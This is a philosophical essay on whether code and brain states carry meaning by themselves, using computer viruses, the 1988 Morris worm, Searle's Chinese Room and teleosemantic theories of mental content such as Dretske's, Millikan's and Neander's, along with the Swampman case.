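A virus cannot read a disk or write to a file without help. The computer scientists Matt Webster and Grant Malcolm include this help in their formal models of viruses. They use the psychologist James Gibson's term *affordance* for an action that one thing allows another to perform. For example, an operating system may let a virus read data from a disk. On this approach, a description of how a virus reproduces has to cover its surroundings as well as its code.

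Whether a program can copy itself depends partly on what its environment allows. Thimbleby and colleagues imagine a programming language that can express any computation but is written in symbols that a running program cannot output. Programs in this language could do arithmetic, sort lists or play chess, but none could print a copy of itself. Similarly, a virus on an ordinary computer cannot infect a program if the system prevents it from changing the program's file.

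Spafford's account of MS-DOS, the operating system of most personal computers at the time, shows how much of a virus's work the host can do. MS-DOS kept a table of addresses in memory, and whenever a program asked for a service, such as opening a file, the computer looked in the table for the address of the code to run. Some viruses changed an address in the table so that every such request ran the virus first. MS-DOS had been designed for a single trusted user and did little to prevent such changes. It then did most of the work of finding files and writing to them for the virus. Seven years after the first significant MS-DOS virus appeared in January 1986, there were several thousand known viruses, most of them for this system.

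Genes need a host in much the same way. A biological virus is little more than genetic material in a shell and cannot make proteins by itself. Once it enters a suitable cell, the cell's machinery builds new viruses from the viral genes. Cells also use their own DNA in the two ways von Neumann described. They use it as instructions for making proteins, and they copy it letter by letter when they divide, regardless of what it codes for.

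Like the byte 76, a sequence of genetic letters can mean different things in different places. In most human genes, the three letters UGA in the RNA copy of the gene mark the end of a protein. In human mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, the same three letters add a building block called tryptophan, and the protein continues. Biologists can look up both meanings in a table, but the cell's molecules work without one, and did so for more than a billion years before there were biologists.

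The comparison with genes helps answer the objection about designers, because nobody designed the genetic code. If genes can direct the making of proteins without a designer or a reader, then directing a process does not in general require a mind. The comparison is less helpful for the question of meaning, because philosophers and biologists still disagree about whether genes carry a message literally or only figuratively.

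Thimbleby and colleagues also warn against taking the biological comparison too far. It encourages people to look for a fixed stretch of code that makes something a virus, like a gene for a disease. Some computer viruses rewrite their code every time they spread, so two copies may have few bytes in common. The researchers prefer to define a virus by what an infected program does.

### The worm of November 1988

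On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program onto the internet. It was a worm, which, unlike a virus, runs independently and does not have to change other programs. Spafford writes that it copied itself onto thousands of machines. People usually quote a figure of about 6,000, or a tenth of the computers then connected, but this was a rough estimate.

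The worm depended on what its hosts could run. It first sent a short program written in C, which the host's own compiler translated into machine code. This program then fetched the main part of the worm in two versions, one for VAX computers and one for Sun 3 workstations, and tried to run them. A computer of another kind might receive the bytes but would not become infected.

One way the worm entered machines was through finger, a service that tells people who is logged in. Finger was designed to receive a user's name. The worm sent it a message too long for the space available, so the end spilled over into other parts of memory and caused the machine to execute some of the "name" as instructions. This worked on VAX computers, but on Suns the message only crashed the service, because the instructions were for a VAX. In both cases, the people who had written and installed finger regarded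 the message as a name.

Few people knew that night what the program was. Administrators saw their machines slow down, often because many copies of the worm were running at once, and some disconnected their networks. Teams at Berkeley and MIT analyzed the program over the next few days. Their work helped to stop the worm, but it had already spread by then, so its spread did not depend on their understanding it.

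Only Morris understood the code from the beginning, and someone could say that the worm's bytes were instructions because he intended them as instructions. His intentions explain why the bytes existed and why they were in that order, but not what happened once the program was running, since it spread much faster than he had expected. A friend of his sent out an anonymous warning with advice on how to stop it, but the network was so congested that the message reached most people too late. By then the hosts were running the worm as written, regardless of what Morris wanted.

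### Who decides what counts as harm?

The case for the observer is much stronger when we ask what makes a program malicious. Morris's trial depended on questions about people. A jury convicted him in 1990, and an appeal court later held that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter computers without permission, but not that he meant to damage them. The court could not have learned from the code who had permission to use which machine.

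Thimbleby and colleagues argue that calling something damage always assumes somebody's values and intentions. A programmer developing a compiler may replace parts of the system and rebuild many other programs, which is technically hard to distinguish from what an attacker does. They find the same difficulty with a *trojan*, a program that appears useful but also does something its user does not want.

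One of their examples is a fake login screen that looks exactly like the real one, records the user's name and password, and then hands over to the real login program so that the user notices nothing. As a first approximation, they say that two programs stand in the trojan relation if they behave noticeably differently in some state of the computer. This relation is symmetric, so it also makes the real login program a trojan version of the fake one. To say which is the trojan, we have to know which program the user wanted to run.

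Thimbleby and colleagues' final definitions also depend on how much a user can check. An infected program has to look like the original for most purposes, or people would call it faulty. The researchers therefore compare programs using tests that don't examine the whole computer, since no user has time to do that. A program might count as a trojan for someone who can make only a few checks, while someone with better tools might spot it at once.

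A program that copies itself isn't necessarily harmful. Cohen described a virus that would ask for permission, compress a program to save space, attach itself to the program, and unpack it when someone wanted to use it. He cited studies suggesting this would save more than half the space programs took up on an average system. According to Spafford, the first worms, which researchers at Xerox wrote in the early 1980s, did useful jobs such as delivering mail and shutting down idle workstations. He also says that most people in the field consider a "good virus" a contradiction in terms. If they are right, a program counts as a virus partly because people don't want it.

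The word "virus" is rather like "weed" in this respect. A plant is a weed only because gardeners don't want it there. The same plant may be a crop in the next field, and its seeds will germinate in either place. Similarly, whether a self-copying program is an attack or an update may depend on what the owners of the machines have agreed to, but the program can copy itself on those machines either way.

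### Is a virus a physical object?

The American philosopher Eric Steinhart holds that a virus is a physical object, and there are good reasons to agree. Each copy of a virus is in a particular place, such as a region of a disk. It came into existence at a certain time, and it can cause other things to happen. Overwriting that region destroys the copy without affecting those on other machines.

A copy of a virus on a disk may not be an object in its own right. Copying the virus changes how some spots on the disk are magnetised, but it doesn't add a new part to the disk. The virus is the arrangement of those spots. A knot in a rope is similar. We can tie it, move it along the rope or undo it, and it can stop the rope from slipping through a ring, but it would be odd to count it as a second object alongside the rope. Whether we call the virus an object or a state of one, it is physical and can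 have effects that don't depend on an interpreter.

The name "Vienna virus" refers to a kind of program rather than a single physical object, just as "measles virus" refers to a kind of particle. The Vienna virus ran on MS-DOS and existed in many copies and, after someone published its source code, in many variants. Thimbleby and colleagues ask whether all the variants should count as the same virus. People may have to settle this by agreement, but their decision won't affect how or whether each copy spreads.

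Steinhart's claim is therefore plausible for individual copies, and it undermines the idea that a virus exists only in the mind of someone who interprets it. But it doesn't show that the virus has any content. A forest fire is also physical and spreads without an interpreter, yet it isn't about trees. A malicious purpose doesn't give the code content of its own either. A tripwire is malicious because someone put it there to hurt people, but it isn't about anyone. If a virus's code is about something, such as the files it infects, the reason must lie elsewhere, perhaps in how the program uses its internal states to keep track of those files.

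## Does code mean anything to the machine that runs it?

A computer virus can run even when nobody at the machine understands its code. Some philosophers think the code's effects give it a minimal meaning for the machine. John Searle's best-known argument is against the stronger claim that a machine could understand a language just by running the right program, but it is also a challenge to this weaker one.

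### The Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers will say that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention this. The program could give similar answers because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants, and some people concluded that it literally understood the stories.

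Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to which others, identifying them only by shape. People outside call some of the writing a story and some of it questions, and they call the symbols he passes out answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them.

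He later set out the argument in numbered steps in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990):

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics.
4. So programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds.

The room is meant to support step 3. If following the program were enough for understanding Chinese, Searle would understand Chinese, and he doesn't.

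Searle takes the syntax for granted in this argument, but not in his later one about the 0s and 1s. Someone can accept that a chip has a syntax of its own and still agree with Searle that the syntax means nothing to the chip.

Searle denies that anything could understand just because it runs a certain program. Any intentionality that computers appear to have is, he writes, "solely in the minds of those who program them and those who use them". He accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, and he allows that Martians with a different chemistry might think too.

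### Does the whole room understand?

According to the *systems reply*, the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Bojadžiev defends this reply in *Meaning, Understanding, Self-Reference* (1991). He points out that the man does only the processor's job, and nobody has claimed that a processor without a program or data understands anything. He borrows Steve Torrance's comparison to a washing machine, which washes clothes although its motor alone does not.

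Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He concludes that the system wouldn't either, because it is just a part of him.

Bojadžiev objects that this confuses physical containment with functional containment. Wherever the rules are stored, Searle is still only the agent who carries them out. A part can also have a property that the whole lacks, as a car's tyres are inflatable though the car isn't. A letter to The New York Review of Books complains that Searle hides the difference between levels by describing the rest of the system as "bits of paper", which makes it sound like a trivial addition to the man.

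These objections show that a system inside Searle might understand Chinese, but not that it does. Searle says the only reason to think it does is that it gives the right outputs for its inputs. But his stomach also takes things in, processes them and passes things out, and at some level of description it runs a program. He adds that the English system in his head knows the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

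The computer scientist Rohit Parikh has an example of what the Chinese system lacks. Parikh, in *Language as Social Software*, imagines a language called Penglish, which is like English except that "potato" means tomato and "tomato" means potato. Jane has no potatoes, John gives her five, and he asks for three back. The answer "two potatoes" is correct in both languages, so someone who has only the rules for answering such questions can't tell which vegetable they are about. A speaker of the language can go to a grocer, ask for potatoes and refuse tomatoes. (Searle denies that a robot body would give a program any understanding, while Parikh thinks that the Chinese Room would be no argument against a robot that could shop like this.)

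Longer stories make the swap harder. If the rules also produce "tomatoes are red", the sentence is false in Penglish, where it means that potatoes are red. We would have to change the meaning of "red" as well, and then of the words for other red things. Philosophers have worked out ways to reinterpret an entire language, but Bojadžiev notes that these would apply equally to what Searle says in ordinary English.

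### Meaning from relations among symbols

William Rapaport rejects step 3. In "Semantics as Syntax" (*APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers*, 2017), he argues that a program could understand a natural language just by suitably manipulating the symbols in its knowledge base according to their form.

He defines syntax broadly, as the properties of the marks in a system and the relations among them. Semantics involves two systems, such as a set of words and the things they stand for. The things also have properties and relations to one another, so by his definition the second system has a syntax too. If a machine contains both systems, the links between them are also relations among marks inside the machine, so the semantics is part of the machine's syntax.

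Suppose a story program links the word "hamburger" to stored pictures of hamburgers and to a record that people eat them. Searle could reply that he might have the pictures in the Chinese room too, as rows of numbers, and still not know what they showed. Rapaport (1985) argued that a program that attached meanings to its symbols would also do so by following an algorithm. He thinks understanding works this way, whereas Searle regards it as more shuffling of symbols.

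Rapaport argues that implementation is semantic interpretation, giving compiling and executing a program as one example. On this view, every running program is interpreted, but only in the sense that a machine executes it, and Searle never doubted that computers execute programs.

Relations among symbols can limit what the symbols could stand for, as the red tomatoes show, but they don't explain why the symbols stand for anything at all. The philosopher Aaron Sloman, who also believes that machines can understand symbols, recognizes this difficulty. If a machine could understand a symbol only by translating it into another, it would have to translate the second symbol too, and so on without end, so some symbol has to mean something without being translated.

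### What does an address refer to?

Sloman (1985), in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, looks for such symbols in ordinary computers, including those that run no artificial intelligence programs. On the Z80 processor, the hexadecimal bytes 3A, 00 and 40 form one instruction. The first makes the chip copy a byte from memory into register A, and the other two give that byte's address. The low-order byte of the address comes first, so the address is 64 × 256 + 0 = 16,384.

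On Sloman's view, the two address bytes refer to location 16,384, and they do so for the computer itself. His definitions, slightly simplified, are:

- *Reference:* a symbol S refers to an object O for a machine U if S makes U's activities involve O.
- *Command:* S denotes an action A to U if S makes U do A.
- *Statement:* S means to U that P is the case if, in certain contexts, S causes U to do certain things only if P is the case.

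He calls the result "a primitive type of meaning" and denies that it merely derives from people. A processor's circuits connect the bytes to the location whether or not a programmer is thinking about it, while nothing in a filing cabinet full of addresses connects them to the places they name.

Sloman doesn't claim much for this kind of meaning. He thinks it implausible that the story programs of the time could really think about parties or murders. He also says that machines that only store information and execute instructions lack a major part of human understanding, because nothing matters to them. For anything to matter to them, they would need desires and preferences of their own. He treats understanding as a cluster of abilities, some of which computers have, and considers it pointless to ask which abilities are necessary for real understanding.

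The British philosopher Margaret Boden made a similar case in 1988. She pointed out that Searle deals with two languages in his room, because he reads Chinese symbols and follows rules written in English. A program's instructions are more like the rules, since they make the machine do things. Boden concluded that a program isn't all syntax, and that its effects give it a "toehold in semantics". But she didn't think these effects would give a story program the meaning of "restaurant".

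However, the English rules affect what Searle does because he understands them, whereas the bytes affect a processor directly. To conclude that the bytes mean something to the processor, Boden has to show that their effects are enough to give them meaning, even without understanding.

### What an instruction does and what a program denotes

Programming theory has two kinds of semantics. *Operational semantics* describes what happens inside the computer as a program runs. *Denotational semantics* pairs the program with a mathematical object, such as the function it computes. Parikh shows that a program's operational semantics doesn't determine its denotational semantics.

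His example is a program that sets x to 2 and y to 3, then sets z to x × y. Suppose the machine represents a number n as n copies of the letter a. It stores aa for x and aaa for y, then produces aaaaaa for z. Under this encoding, it has calculated that 2 × 3 = 6.

Now let n + 1 copies of the letter stand for n, so that a single a can stand for 0. The strings aa, aaa and aaaaaa then stand for 1, 2 and 5. The same machine code has run, but it has computed the function

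g(m, n) = (m + 1) × (n + 1) − 1

since g(1, 2) = 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. Parikh concludes that the machine code alone doesn't determine which function it computes. It also depends on the code for numbers, the original program and the compiler that translated it.

Sloman has a stronger case for memory locations than for numbers. Renumbering a computer's memory on paper doesn't change which cell the circuits reach. But if a machine only turns aa and aaa into aaaaaa, its behavior doesn't show whether aa stands for 2 or 1. Sloman could answer that computers also use numbers to count. If the string aa controls a loop and the loop runs twice, that is a reason to say aa stands for 2. His definition of what makes a symbol refer to a number mentions counting, but a machine that only multiplies gives us no such reason.

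The word "semantics" doesn't settle whether the machine's states are about anything. An engineer could describe what happens inside a washing machine after each turn of the dial as exactly as a programming language's semantics describes what code does. Boden and Sloman have to show that the effects of code amount to meaning.

### Causes without aboutness

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, argues that code has effects on the machine that runs it but no meaning for it. He uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule, which requires understanding it, and merely acting in accordance with it. Müller says a computer merely acts in accordance with rules, like a vending machine that delivers a can when someone inserts coins and presses a button. The word "End" on a washing machine's display means something only to the person waiting for the laundry.

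He is replying to the American philosopher John Haugeland, who held that we can understand a computer as executing a program only if we take its processor to respond to the instructions as meaningful. Even if Haugeland is right about how we understand computers, it doesn't follow that the processor finds anything meaningful. By Sloman's definition of a command, even the bytes that the 6502's designers left unassigned denote actions, since the chip responds to them. Müller could say these bytes show how little the definition requires. A door key is an even simpler case: it makes a lock open, but few people would say it tells the lock to open.

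Sloman can reply that a key satisfies only one of his conditions. A computer can also copy an address, compare it with another, add one to it, or use it in a test that decides what happens next. This makes the computer's use of symbols more like ours, but Sloman's definition of reference still leaves no room for misrepresentation. Suppose a fault in the Z80's wiring fixes the last binary digit of every address at 1. The bytes for location 16,384 now make the chip read location 16,385. An engineer would say that the chip had read the wrong location. By Sloman's definition, though, the bytes now refer to 16,385, so the chip has read the right one.

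### A false "yes"

None of these philosophers used the Morris worm as an example, but one of its routines is a good illustration because its result could be wrong. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) describes how a copy of the worm checked whether another copy was already running on the same machine. It tried to connect to port 23357, a numbered connection point where an earlier copy might be waiting. If something answered, the two programs exchanged numbers to verify that both were copies of the worm.

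Each copy then sent the other a random number. If the sum was even, the new copy set a variable called *pleasequit* to 1, and if it was odd, the older copy did. That copy exited later, after trying some of the 432 passwords on its built-in list. One copy in seven skipped the check and never exited in this way. Spafford thinks the exception was probably a precaution against someone putting a fake worm on the port.

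A defender could have built a fake worm that waited at the port, gave the correct response and read the new copy's random number. It would reply with an odd number if that number was odd and an even number if it was even. The sum would always be even, so the new copy would set *pleasequit* to 1 and later exit, although there was no other worm on the machine.

Someone on Searle's side has to say that this "yes" is false only for people. The code made the new copy respond to correct answers at port 23357, and it received them. Morris or Spafford would interpret the exchange as "another worm is running here", and on this view the mistake exists only under that interpretation.

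The new copy of the worm prepares to exit only if something at the port answers correctly, which a good imitation can also do. Under Sloman's definition of a statement, the exchange therefore means "there is a worm or a good imitation here", which is true even when an imitation answers. This is awkward for defenders of his definition, who need a reason to exclude imitations from the meaning before they can call the exchange false.

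The purpose of the worm's check for other copies could explain why the "yes" is false when a fake answers on the port. Exiting reduces duplication only if another worm stays behind, and with a fake on the port the machine may end up with none. Theories that base content on function rely on facts of this kind. But the purpose seems to have been Morris's. He presumably wanted to stop machines from filling up with copies and slowing down. A copy gained nothing by exiting, and copies that skipped the check had longer to spread. If the "yes" is false because the check failed to do what Morris wanted, its content is derived from him.

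A more robust worm might have checked the port again before exiting and changed *pleasequit* back to 0 if nothing answered. Sloman lists detecting and correcting errors among the conditions for understanding, and what such a worm did would depend on whether the "yes" was reliable. Searle could still memorise the extra steps and carry them out without knowing that they had anything to do with worms.

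Searle's side has a problem too. Hunters put wooden decoys on a lake, and a wild duck lands beside them. We could say that the duck has responded correctly to duck-shaped objects, just as the worm responded correctly to the right numbers. Most people would insist that the duck has made a mistake, and that this doesn't depend on how anyone interprets it. Searle thinks it natural to credit animals with intentional states because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and because their bodies are made of similar stuff to ours. Those are reasons to believe that the duck's state is about something, but they don't explain why it is about ducks rather than anything duck-shaped.

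## What could make a brain state be about something without an interpreter?

A duck that lands beside a decoy seems to have made a mistake, whether or not anyone interprets its brain. Suppose the duck's brain state were about ducks only because an observer interpreted it that way. The observer's interpretation is also a brain state. If it needs an interpreter too, we need a second observer, then a third, and no state in the series ever gets a meaning.

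Putting the interpreter inside the head doesn't explain how a brain state can be about something. In David Marr's theory of vision, processing starts with a flat pattern of light on the retina and ends with a description of the solid objects in front of the viewer. Searle asks who reads the description. If some part of the brain does, that part needs a reader of its own. Philosophers call an imagined reader inside the head a *homunculus*, or little man.

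The regress would stop if some brain states were about things without an interpreter. Philosophers disagree about what could make this true, and Daniel Dennett argues that nothing makes brain states be about things in the way most other philosophers want.

### The frog and the pellet

A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark things that move across its view. In a pond these are mostly insects, but the frog will also swallow a lead pellet that an experimenter tosses past it. A frog with damage to a part of the brain called the thalamus may even try to catch the experimenter's hand. Whether the frog is mistaken depends on what the state that makes it snap is about:

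| If the state is about | Fly | Edible beetle | Lead pellet | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Frog food | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Small, dark, moving things | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Whatever causes the state | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The last row shows what happens if a state is simply about whatever causes it. Each new cause becomes part of the content, so the frog can never be wrong. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because the content grows into a list such as "fly or beetle or pellet or hand". The Morris worm's check for other copies raises the same problem, because its content would be "a worm or a good imitation".

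A thought can also be caused by something it isn't about, even when nobody is mistaken. If a friend's story about his dog reminds a woman of her childhood cat, the story causes her thought, but the thought is about the cat. A theory of content has to exclude such causes without relying on someone to say which ones count.

### Searle: brains cause intentionality

When Searle sees a car coming towards him, light sets off electrochemical reactions in his retina and brain that end in a visual experience. He regards this experience as a biological event, as concrete as digestion. It needs no inner interpreter to be about the car, because having the experience is already seeing a car.

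In other work from the early 1990s, Searle tied intentionality to consciousness. People always think of a thing under some aspect. Someone who has never heard of H₂O can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same stuff. Searle argued that which of the two she wants depends on how the desire seems to her when she is conscious of it. Her behaviour and her neurons can't settle the question, since whatever moves her towards one moves her towards the other. He concluded that an unconscious state has content only if it could become conscious. On this view, a sleeper can believe that Paris is in France, because she could bring the belief to mind when awake. A process in the retina that nobody could become aware of has no content.

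On this view, the frog's state is about something only if that state is, or could become, part of the frog's experience. The frog is wrong if it sees the pellet as food and right if it sees only a dark speck. If frogs have no experiences, the snap is a reflex and can't be mistaken.

The best argument for Searle's view is how certain we are of our own thoughts. Someone who is thinking about water knows what she is thinking about without being told by an interpreter or a biologist. But the view gives us no way to choose between the rows of the table, because nobody knows what a frog experiences. It also doesn't explain why certain reactions in the brain cause an experience of a car rather than of something else, which Searle leaves to neuroscience.

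### Dretske: states recruited for what they indicate

The American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to build content out of natural information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, he defined *indication* strictly. A state R indicates a condition C if, given the local circumstances,

P(C | R) = 1

that is, if C is certain whenever R occurs. In a district where only people ring doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. If the residents start making their bell-pushes out of nuts and squirrels press them, it no longer does.

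A brain state R can't indicate a condition C when C is absent, so indication alone can't explain how R could misrepresent. Dretske therefore added the idea of function. On his account, R represents C if some process recruited R to control a movement because R indicated C. R then has the function of indicating C, and a thing can have a function it fails to perform. A smoke alarm with a flat battery still has the function of indicating smoke, and a brain state can likewise have the function of indicating C and occur when C is absent.

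Dretske saw that an organism's history may not settle what function its internal states have. His example was certain ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacteria's history seems to support both descriptions, because those with such magnets survived by following the field to the sediment. The frog's case is similar, since it finds food by responding to small, dark, moving things.

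In 1986 Dretske proposed that learning determines what a brain state is about. A person can recognise rain by its sound on the roof or by wet umbrellas in the hall. Because she can always learn another sign, no fixed list covers everything that could put her in that state, so the state is about the rain that all the signs indicate. An inborn reflex that relies on one sign has no such definite content, so on this version of the theory we can't say that the pellet fools the frog.

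Barry Loewer objected that a creature learns no new signs after it dies, so the list of signs is closed. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of training, after which a wrong response would count as an error rather than as part of the lesson. He also doubted that training often meets Dretske's strict standard, which requires R to occur only with C until training ends. The proposal also had the awkward consequence that inborn perception could not misrepresent anything. In 1988 Dretske dropped the learning requirement, except for content that explains a creature's behaviour.

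### Teleosemantics: what the mechanisms are for

*Teleosemantics* is the view that a state's content is fixed by the biological or learned function of the mechanisms that produce and use it. Dretske's theory is one version. Supporters of teleosemantics usually explain a mechanism's function by its history. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive and so helps to explain why we have hearts. Pumping is therefore a heart's function, even if the heart has stopped.

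Ruth Millikan explains what a signal means by looking at its *consumer*, the system that uses it. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. On her account, the slap means danger because diving helped beavers only when there was danger. In the frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so the signal means that there is frog food there, and a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake.

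Millikan doesn't share Dretske's requirement that, given a signal, the probability of what it indicates must be 1. A beaver's tail slap could mean danger even if most slaps were false alarms, provided that diving when the danger was real saved enough beavers for natural selection to preserve the signal.

However, the snap also did the frog no good if the fly was diseased or a crow was nearby, so critics object that on Millikan's theory the signal should mean something like "healthy food with no crow about". Paul Pietroski invented the *kimu* to make a related point. These colour-blind creatures acquire a mutation that puts them in a brain state B when they see red. They enjoy it, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. Millikan accepts that B then means roughly "fewer snorf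 this way", although a kimu may never have seen a snorf. Pietroski replies that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would walk straight to it.

Karen Neander looks instead at the mechanism that produces the state. Natural selection can favour only abilities that some ancestors had, and no frog's visual system has ever responded to nutritional value. Frogs' eyes and brains respond to small, dark, moving things, and selection favoured this response because such things were often food. On her theory, the state is about small, dark, moving things, so the frog that snaps at a pellet is right about what it sees, while the damaged frog that snaps at a hand is wrong.

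Neander also explains why the state is about the object rather than the light that reaches the eye. The visual system responds to the object by responding to the light, not the other way round. Selection favoured the response to light as a means of responding to the object.

The idea of function alone can't settle the disagreement between Millikan and Neander, because a trait can be selected for several effects at once. In Neander's example, a gene changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, which lets the animal take up more oxygen, move to higher ground and reach better pasture. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects. Similarly, the frog's detector helped frogs both by responding to dark specks and by getting them fed. Millikan and Neander use different rules to choose between these effects, so they reach different conclusions about the pellet.

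Nicholas Shea, who developed his account most fully in a 2018 book, requires both information and function. A state has to carry information about a condition, and that information has to explain how the system achieves some result that selection, learning or the creature's own survival has made stable. For the frog, that result is getting fed, which favours the view that its state is about food and that responding to a pellet is a mistake. The information requirement also helps with the crow, because the frog's state carries no information about crows if it occurs just as often with one nearby as without.

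None of these theories gives us the first row of the table, because beetles nourish frogs just as flies do. David Papineau accepts that content may be indeterminate in creatures without separate beliefs and desires. This seems harmless for a frog but matters more for people. Frances Egan, in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, writes that neither the current informational theories nor the function-based ones pick out contents as precise as those we assume mental states have.

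Fodor's example is a figure with three straight sides, which must also have three angles. A child can think about the sides without thinking about the angles, but natural selection could hardly favour a response to one and not the other. Defenders of teleosemantics can reply that the two thoughts are about the same property and differ only in the mental representations that carry them, or that the child builds the thoughts from simpler concepts of sides and angles. They still have to explain how anyone builds a concept such as democracy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls sophisticated concepts the most serious objection to these theories.

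### Swampman

If teleosemantics is right, a frog's brain state is about something even if nobody ever interprets it. The state therefore has original intentionality, and its content is intrinsic in the sense that it doesn't depend on an interpreter. But the content does depend on what happened to the frog's ancestors, so it isn't intrinsic in the stricter sense of depending on nothing outside the frog.

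In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson illustrated this kind of dependence by imagining that a random collision of particles in a swamp produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and appears to discuss philosophy. But no process of selection or learning produced Swampman's brain, so according to teleosemantics its states have no functions and are not about anything. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which this implication was the main reason naturalistic philosophers gave for rejecting teleosemantics.

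On almost any view, Swampman can't remember Davidson's childhood, because he never had a childhood, and he is wrong if he thinks he is going home to his wife. It is harder to say whether he can have any true or false thoughts at all, such as the thought that there is a tree in front of him.

Dretske tried to weaken the intuition that Swampman's brain states can be about something. He imagined that a storm in a junkyard had assembled a copy of his old car, a Toyota Tercel, with a needle on the dashboard that didn't move as the tank emptied. Dretske denied that this was a broken fuel gauge, because nobody had made the needle to measure fuel. We might at first call it one, and he thought we should correct our first reaction to Swampman in the same way. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, takes a similar line on "Boltzmann-Sally", a duplicate who forms by chance in a world with no other living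 things. He admits that he has to make an effort not to credit her with experiences that represent something, and not to think that her experience of red is *supposed* to be triggered by something red. He regards these as the same error.

Millikan and Neander also reply by comparing content to water. Twater looks like water but isn't water, because its hidden nature is different. They argue that content may also have a hidden nature, a historical one. Swampman would then only seem to have thoughts, however strongly we felt that he had them. This reply makes teleosemantics consistent with the Swampman story, but the evidence for the theory has to come from how well it explains real animals.

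The Swampman case is harder if what someone experiences depends only on the present state of his brain, because Swampman then sees red when Davidson would. It then seems to him that something is red, and it is hard to describe this without giving his state content. Dretske avoided the problem by denying that Swampman is conscious, which many people find even less believable.

A middle position gives Swampman content after a while. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, requires only that some function-conferring cause explain why the relevant structures are *still* there. Suppose Swampman steps around a tree, and his brain keeps the connections that helped him do so. Those connections now have a history, even if only a few minutes long. This view is easier to accept than one on which he never has thoughts, but it still implies that he had none when he first opened his eyes.

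### A pattern that reads its own description

In 2015, the physicist Jochen Szangolies tried to end the regress with a formal model. He starts from the idea that a symbol's meaning is the action it brings about. If the man in Searle's Chinese room learns to draw a circle whenever he receives a certain symbol, he can work out what the symbol means, but only because he already has a mind. Szangolies wanted a symbol that needs no such reader, and he found a model for it in John von Neumann's self-copying machine.

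That machine uses one description of itself, stored on a tape, both as instructions and as something to copy. In the terms of *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a constructor follows the description and a controller determines when. *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (2012) calls the controller a "supervisory unit" because it keeps the two uses of the tape apart.

Szangolies's machines are patterns on a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. If pattern P causes pattern Q to build R, then R is what P means to Q. A self-copying pattern contains its own description and acts on it, so in his terms it means something to itself. He then lets sensory input alter the pattern. The sight of an apple might change it so that the next copy includes an extra part, which makes an arm reach out. Reaching succeeds only if an apple is there, and this is supposed to make the pattern about an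 apple.

What an action needs to succeed isn't enough to determine what a brain pattern is about, because success usually depends on more than one thing. Making apple sauce requires a working stove as well as an apple. The pattern's cause isn't enough either, since an oddly shaped pear might set off the same pattern as an apple. Szangolies suggests combining the two tests, so that the pattern is about whatever both causes it and is needed for the action to succeed. Ideally only the apple passes both, because the pear can't become apple sauce and the stove doesn't cause the pattern. He admits that this needs more work.

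A bigger problem is that the constructor reads the tape only in the sense of executing it. It is an interpreter that follows the tape much as a processor follows a virus's code. The model shows that a system can carry out its own description without outside help, but this stops the regress of meaning only if carrying out a description is enough for meaning. Boden and Sloman defended that claim, and Müller rejected it.

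Szangolies counts only actions that can succeed or fail. Water falling on a rock can make it vibrate or move, but he calls these mere reactions because they can't succeed or fail. He then needs to explain why reaching for an apple can do so when nobody is judging it. A history of reaching that fed the creature or its ancestors would explain this, but the model would then depend on the same facts as teleosemantics.

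### Dennett's vending machine

Dennett thinks the search for original intentionality is a mistake. He argues from the example of a vending machine that can't distinguish American quarters from Panamanian quarter-balboas. In the United States, the machine makes an error if it accepts a quarter-balboa or a metal slug. If someone ships it to Panama and it comes to be used there for quarter-balboas, accepting an American quarter becomes the error, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

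Dennett asks whether a vending machine in Panama is correct to accept its first quarter-balboa. If the local drinks company chose the machine because it could recognise quarter-balboas, then accepting the coin is already correct. If the machine arrived by accident, its state means nothing until somebody gives it a job. Most philosophers accept this about a vending machine because they think its meanings come from people anyway, but Dennett says the same about human thoughts.

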